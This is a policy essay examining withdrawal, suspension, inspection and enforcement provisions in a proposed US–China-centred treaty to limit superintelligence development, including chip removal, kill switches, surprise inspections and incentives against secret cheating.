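Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place makes a fast breakout possible, and that a state without chips or the factories to make them might need a decade or more to break out. They would leave the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI. The hardest step, removing the chips, therefore comes during a withdrawing state's last year of membership, when it has the least reason to cooperate.

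### Suspension, review and expiry

A government under pressure might stay in an AI agreement if it could suspend some of its duties before resorting to withdrawal. Article XV does not provide for this. A treaty could, for example, let a state withhold commercially sensitive code from inspectors for 60 days while the inspectors continued to monitor its chips. Suspending the limits on training would be a mistake because, as with weapons, the state would keep whatever it had built during the suspension.

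Someone also has to judge quickly whether a state's reasons are genuine. The WTO took twenty months to rule on the American steel tariffs. Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

Faster review leaves less time to correct mistakes, especially when the evidence comes from intelligence services that won't reveal their sources. A panel of experts could reduce the risk of mistakes if it had permanent staff and access to the chips. It should also be able to publish its findings without the Council's approval, since otherwise the United States or China could use its veto to suppress a finding against itself. Neither is likely to give up that veto, but letting the panel publish findings would limit their power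 less than letting it impose penalties.

The draft already uses automatic expiry, but only for emergency restrictions. The head of its technical body may tighten a computing limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A state's exception from its duties could likewise end after thirty days unless the other parties renewed it. The other parties would have to decide, because a government can easily renew its own exception, as Austria did with its border controls. However, some emergencies will outlast any deadline, and a rival could refuse renewal just to cause harm. Expiry can also remove a restriction that is still needed, since under the draft either power could let an emergency limit lapse.

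### Duties after exit, and floors during emergencies

An AI agreement could keep a state's chips subject to inspection after the state withdraws, much as many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments after a party withdraws. The state would still have to let the inspectors in, as it would under similar proposals for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, which would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters without its cooperation. The switches would be more reliable than a promise, but in a crisis over Taiwan, for example, each government might fear losing the data centres that its economy and armed forces relied on. A hacker who gained control of a switch could also shut them down.

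As a last resort, Article XII of the draft allows members to sabotage or bomb facilities to stop any state from building superintelligence, including one that has left the agreement, if doing so is necessary and proportionate. Members promise not to retaliate, but a former member would no longer be bound by that promise and might have nuclear weapons. The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but Iran responded by restricting inspections.

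An agreement might include a short list of rules that apply even in an emergency, forbidding the parties to train AI systems above a set computing limit, interfere with chip monitoring or shut down the incident channel. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions could be added to the list, but "involved" is vague enough to include an officer who approves every target an AI system suggests after thinking about each for a few seconds. A computing limit is clearer but goes out of date as methods improve, so the parties would have to lower it regularly.

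### Making open exit cheaper than secret cheating

A government that wants to escape its duties can leave openly or cheat in secret. Suppose it would lose 100 units by leaving openly and 200 if caught cheating. If the chance of being caught is 30 per cent, the expected loss from cheating is 60, so the government cheats. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, the expected loss is 120, so it leaves openly.

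The drafters could also lower the penalty for open exit to below 60, but a penalty that low would not deter an exit that might endanger everyone. Better detection is the safer way to close the gap, and the MIRI draft provides for up to twenty surprise inspections per country each year and for whistleblower asylum.

Even so, few governments would want to use the agreement's exit clause. A state that left to build superintelligence would first have to give up the chips it needed, so it would do better to cheat or to defy the agreement openly. The clause is still useful against open defiance, because a state that gave notice but kept its chips would be in clear breach, and the others could respond without waiting for the twelve months to end.

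### Would the major powers join?

Critics can reasonably object that no major power would accept such terms. To withdraw, the United States would have to give up or destroy the chips in nearly all its large data centres. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He points out that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

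Smaller countries have a separate reason to hesitate, because the Executive Council could amend the agreement without their consent, and a country that rejected an amendment could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. However, members would refuse to supply AI chips to non-members. This might pressure smaller countries into joining, but it would not work on the United States or China, whose agreement the system needs.

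Strict terms also benefit each power because they bind its rival. China would have little reason to halt its own projects if the United States could leave in three months with all its chips, and vice versa. An easy exit might therefore attract signatures but leave both sides afraid to halt their projects.

The critics are probably right at present. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A strict treaty would achieve little unless both countries joined.

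Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency measures and build up to the full agreement in stages. The exit terms could also become stricter in stages. Governments could leave a dialogue or a reporting system freely, but any data centre they placed under joint monitoring would stay under it after they withdrew. Each government's first commitment would then be small enough to accept, but in the early years a state could still withdraw with most of its chips unmonitored.
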